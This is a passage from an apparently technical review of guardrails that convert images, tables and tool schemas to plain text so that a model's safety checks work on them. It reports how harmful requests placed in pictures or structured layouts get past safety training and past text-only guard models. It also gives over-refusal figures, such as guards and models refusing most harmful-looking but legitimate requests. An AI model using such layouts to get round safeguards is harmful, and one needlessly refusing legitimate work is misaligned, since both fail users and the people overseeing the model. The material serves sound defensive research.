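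Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, tried this early with images. They gave five vision-language models harmful typed requests alongside harmless pictures. Four of the models answered only about a fifth of the requests harmlessly, but all five answered nearly all of them harmlessly when the pictures were left out. The researchers concluded that images suppress a model's safety training without erasing it.

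In ECSO, the model answers as usual and then checks its answer for harm. If it finds any, it describes the image, guided by the user's question, and answers again using the description instead of the image. When requests came as images of text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers rose from 48% to 90%, averaged over eight kinds of harm. (The paper gives the starting average as 31.7%, but its figures for the eight categories average 48.1%.) When the same requests were typed as text, only 82% of answers were harmless, so removing the image cannot explain the whole gain. The final prompt also included an instruction to answer in a harmless and ethical way, which probably explains the rest.

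### Rewriting the request in plain English

Broomfield and colleagues propose the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, which applies the idea to any input. It converts each prompt to a canonical form, meaning one that is common in both pretraining and safety training, and they chose plain English. A model rewrites the prompt and any attached images as a plain instruction, without answering it, and the protected model then answers that instruction. If it refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the protected model answers the original prompt, and the user receives that answer.

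The researchers tested the guardrail on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, using the two kinds of multi-picture input that had most often led it to give harmful answers. They compared it with NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that has a language model check each message against a policy. The last row shows the conversion and refusal check alone, without GPT-4o's response to the original prompt.

| System | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
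|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| Conversion and refusal check alone | 14% | 6% |

The guardrail stopped about as many harmful requests as NeMo and refused far fewer harmless ones. The four-point rise in over-refusal amounts to seven or eight of the 180 harmless inputs, which is too few to measure the rise precisely.

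Conversion seems to have reduced both kinds of error. GPT-4o refused 13% of the harmless requests in their original layout but only 6% after conversion, and the automatic scorer had wrongly counted most of those 6% as refusals. The full system loses this benefit because every request that passes the check goes back to GPT-4o in the original layout, where it can still be refused needlessly. This loss would matter more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 69% of the same harmless inputs, but Broomfield and colleagues did not test the guardrail with that model.

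The guardrail also depends on the model refusing outright. A newer model trained to give safe partial answers might respond to the rewritten request with general advice instead of refusing. A guardrail that detects only refusals would then let the original request through, in the layout where the model is less careful. For such models, the guardrail would have to test whether the request was unsafe.

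### Judging flattened tools and executing the original schema

SafeKeep, the safeguard that Pan and colleagues built after their schema ablation, has the agent's own model judge whether carrying out a request would be unsafe. The model receives the user's request, the agent's instructions and a plain-text version of the tool descriptions, and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the request goes to the unmodified agent, with its tools in the original JSON schema. If it is yes, the software blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short refusal, which the model completes.

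Adding a judging step could raise refusal even if flattening did nothing. Pan and colleagues therefore built a control, SafeJudge, which has the same two stages but keeps the schema while judging. They tested both methods on AgentHarm, using 176 harmful requests and 176 harmless ones with similar tasks and tools. They report the refusal rate on harmful requests and the overall accuracy. Because the two sets are the same size, the share of harmless requests handled correctly is 2 × accuracy − refusal rate. The table gives percentages, with the harmless shares calculated this way and rounded.

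| Model | Harmful refused, no safeguard | SafeJudge | SafeKeep | Harmless handled, no safeguard | SafeJudge | SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 100 | 86 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 94 | 57 | 87 |
| Average | 23.8 | 45.0 | 70.6 | 98 | 85 | 89 |

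On average, the judging step accounts for 21 points of the increase in refusal and flattening for another 26. Llama strongly affects the flattening average. Judging with the schema hardly helped it, but judging with plain descriptions raised its refusal rate by 66 points. Flattening added an average of 12 points across the other three models.

Flattening the tools improved overall accuracy in all four models, so it helped each of them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This includes GPT-5.4 mini, even though it refused more harmful requests when it judged with the schema. With the schema, it was also more likely to refuse harmless requests, and handled only 57% of them, compared with 87% when the tools were flattened.

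Pan and colleagues stress that SafeKeep raised average accuracy from 60.9% to 79.6%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests handled by about nine points. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, SafeKeep would stop roughly one more harmful request in every two thousand requests and turn away almost 190 more legitimate ones. The number turned away in practice should be much smaller, because AgentHarm's harmless requests were designed to resemble its harmful ones, but a developer would want to measure it on ordinary traffic before switching the safeguard on.

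### Safeguards that read only some channels

A safeguard can only check the input it receives. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested this with guard models placed in front of vision-language models. They sent 100 harmful requests as typed text, then sent the same words as pictures with a neutral typed question. The words in the pictures were plainly written, with nothing hidden.

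| Guard | Reads | Typed requests blocked | Requests in pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Text and images | 99 | 99 |

The two text guards did not misjudge the pictures. They never received them, and they blocked none of the harmless pictures either.

The refusal rate of the whole system can hide this. With InternVL3-8B, the system refused all 100 requests in pictures when it had the multimodal guard, and 91 when it had a text-only guard. The multimodal guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the text-only guard produced none of the 91, which all came from the model itself. Pixtral 12B was less cautious. Without a guard, it gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in pictures. The rate was still about 60% with either text-only guard, but fell to 2% with the multimodal one.

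A text-only guard should be able to check the text in pictures if it is transcribed first, although this experiment did not test that. Other documents could also contain text that reaches the model but not the guard. For example, if the software passes only a spreadsheet's visible cells to the guard but the whole file to the model, the guard will miss a request in a hidden row.

The study also identifies a way conversion experiments could inflate their results, which is to give the judge the original plain request instead of converting the text a user would send. A guard produced 41–45% of the system's refusals when it read disguised requests as a user would send them, but 99% when it read the plain requests behind them. ECSO's largest measured benefit was 63 points when its internal steps received the plain request, but only 3 points, and not statistically significant, when they received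 the text actually sent. Someone testing a table converter could make the same mistake by letting the judge read the sentence from which they made the table, so the test would measure the results of a perfect converter.

In a comparison that included ECSO, Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that the configuration with the best safety score on the Gemini models also refused 74–100% of the matched harmless requests.

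### Meaning lost in conversion

A plant-food label shows how a conversion can keep every word and lose the meaning.

| Seedlings | Mature plants |
|---|---|
| 2 ml per litre | 10 ml per litre |
| Once a month | Once a week |

Converting the label column by column gives "Seedlings: 2 ml per litre, once a month. Mature plants: 10 ml per litre, once a week." Converting it row by row gives "Seedlings, mature plants, 2 ml per litre, 10 ml per litre, once a month, once a week." The second version would pass a word-by-word accuracy check, but it doesn't show which dose belongs to which plants, so someone following it could easily give seedlings five times the right amount.

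Errors like this can change a safety verdict in either direction. A converter might turn a harmful request spread over several cells into a list of unconnected words, which a judge would pass. It might also make a harmless table sound cruel. For example, if a table lists slugs under "Get rid of" and hedgehogs under "Look after", a converter that drops the second heading produces "Get rid of slugs, hedgehogs."

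A flowchart loses the order of its steps if the converter drops the arrows. The converter can instead write each arrow as a sentence, such as "After unplugging the router, wait", but only if it reads arrows better than the model Yoshida and colleagues tested.

Even a complete transcript may not show which part of the page the user means. *COMIC* makes this objection to safeguards that transcribe or caption the whole image. If someone asks for a translation of step 3, a caption of the whole diagram may omit that step or mix it in with the others. COMIC's safeguard identifies the requested operation, finds up to five regions the user might mean, and scores the risk of the operation on each. It uses the highest score, and it also blocks the request if it can't reliably read the text or match the request to a region. This protects against conversion errors but will cause more needless refusals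 when documents are blurred or cluttered.

Captions lose more information than transcripts because they have to summarize a scene. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using untrained Qwen3.5 models on five image-safety benchmarks, where higher scores are safer. The models answered directly, described the image before answering, or passed their description to a separate text-only model that answered instead.

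| Model | Direct answer | Describe, then answer | Text-only model reads the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 |

The two instruction-tuned models became less safe when they described the image first. They could still see the image while answering, so lost detail cannot be the only reason. The base models, which have had less instruction tuning, became somewhat safer, but some of that improvement was spurious. On one benchmark, the smaller base model often scored as safe because it described an empty list in the picture instead of carrying out the request. A converter that misses the request altogether will also look safe.

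Ma and colleagues then trained the models to write better descriptions. A model earned a higher reward when a text-only model, reading only the description, reached the same safety verdict as the trained model's own answer. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's describe-then-answer score to 57.1, which only matched the untrained model's score when answering directly. It raised the 4B base model's score from 40.4 to 59.4. Giving the trained models' descriptions to a larger text-only reader added another 4.7 points to that reader's score, so part of the remaining weakness was in the reader, not the descriptions.

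Transcription has worked better when the harmful content was itself text. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* reports that transcribing and judging the text before answering cut Qwen3-VL's rate of harmful answers from about 67% to 4%, with no false refusals on 300 harmless documents.

Conversion errors do less damage when the plain text is used only to judge the request and the model answers from the original. SafeKeep and the rewriting guardrail both work this way, so a poor conversion can cause a wrong verdict but doesn't affect the answer to a request that passes. When Qwen3.5-4B's descriptions replaced the images altogether, the average score on six ordinary vision benchmarks fell from 56.4 to 46.6.

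### Choosing and paying for a converter

The safest converter is an ordinary program that can undo the layout exactly. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a forty-line parser that turns their shell and Python versions of a tool call back into the original JSON. The guard then receives its usual input and gives its usual verdict, which removes the increase in wrongly blocked actions caused by the shell version. This works only because their program generated the versions in a reversible way. Code that an agent writes itself, with loops and variables, may not correspond to a single tool call that a parser could recover.

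Some of their guards reject plain English sentences and accept only a parsed record with a tool name and arguments, so a converter should produce the form that the particular judge handles best. It should also keep the surrounding explanation. When the researchers removed the agent's stated reason for an action, the guard AgentDoG wrongly blocked 12 percentage points more harmless actions, while Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly blocked 3 points fewer.

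Many documents need a model to convert them to plain text. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a converter at least as capable as the model it protects. If the protected model can read an input that the converter cannot, the judge receives something harmless while the model gets the real request. This happens with many inputs when a weak converter is placed in front of a strong model.

Using the same model to rewrite a document and answer it should reduce the gap but may not close it, because the model can make a mistake in one task and not the other. Some inputs are too hard for the model to rewrite or answer correctly. The models in Broomfield and colleagues' tests understood 45% of typed instructions in Welsh and Tamil but only 3% of those shown as images. When a conversion is doubtful, the software can ask the user for clarification or send the document to a person, which seems better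 than treating an unreadable page as either safe or harmful.

Converting documents first can add considerable computation. The rewriting guardrail calls a model three times for each request it lets through (to rewrite it, answer the rewritten version and answer the original), plus whatever its refusal detector needs. SafeKeep adds one short yes-or-no judgement. In the experiment with Qwen3-VL and two other models, transcribing and judging before answering roughly doubled the length of the output. Text recognition and the search for regions take up most of COMIC's running time. Developers can save money by converting only inputs that contain an image, a file or structured text, since an ordinary typed sentence needs no conversion.

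### Restored refusal as evidence about layout

If a model complies with a harmful request in one layout but refuses it after conversion to plain text, it can judge the content, and something about the original layout kept it from refusing. If the model did the conversion itself, as GPT-4o did, it could also read the original, which is evidence against poor reading as the reason it complied with those requests. The result doesn't show whether the cause is missing safety data or a learned habit of acting on schemas, because conversion would help in both cases.

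SafeKeep gives the cleanest evidence of this kind. With the same requests, instructions and tools, Llama refused far more of the harmful requests when the schema was removed. Each request was an ordinary sentence in both conditions, though, so the result concerns the layout of the material around it.

The evidence from the rewriting guardrail is weaker on this point. Its converter has to state the prompt's core intent, which goes beyond changing the layout. It may join scattered pieces into one blunt sentence that is easier to refuse than the original wording in any layout. A fairer test would have the converter keep the original words where possible.

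If conversion doesn't restore refusal, the result is harder to interpret, because the converter may have lost the harmful meaning or the model may comply with the plain version too. Testing the original plain version separately would distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests written as sentences, 50% of the same requests in tables, and 80% after a converter has turned the tables back into sentences. The table lowers the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, conversion recovers 30 of them, and the remaining 10 are due to what the converter loses. Running the same three tests on harmless requests would show whether conversion also makes the model refuse more of those. No published study seems to have made this comparison for tables, forms or slides.
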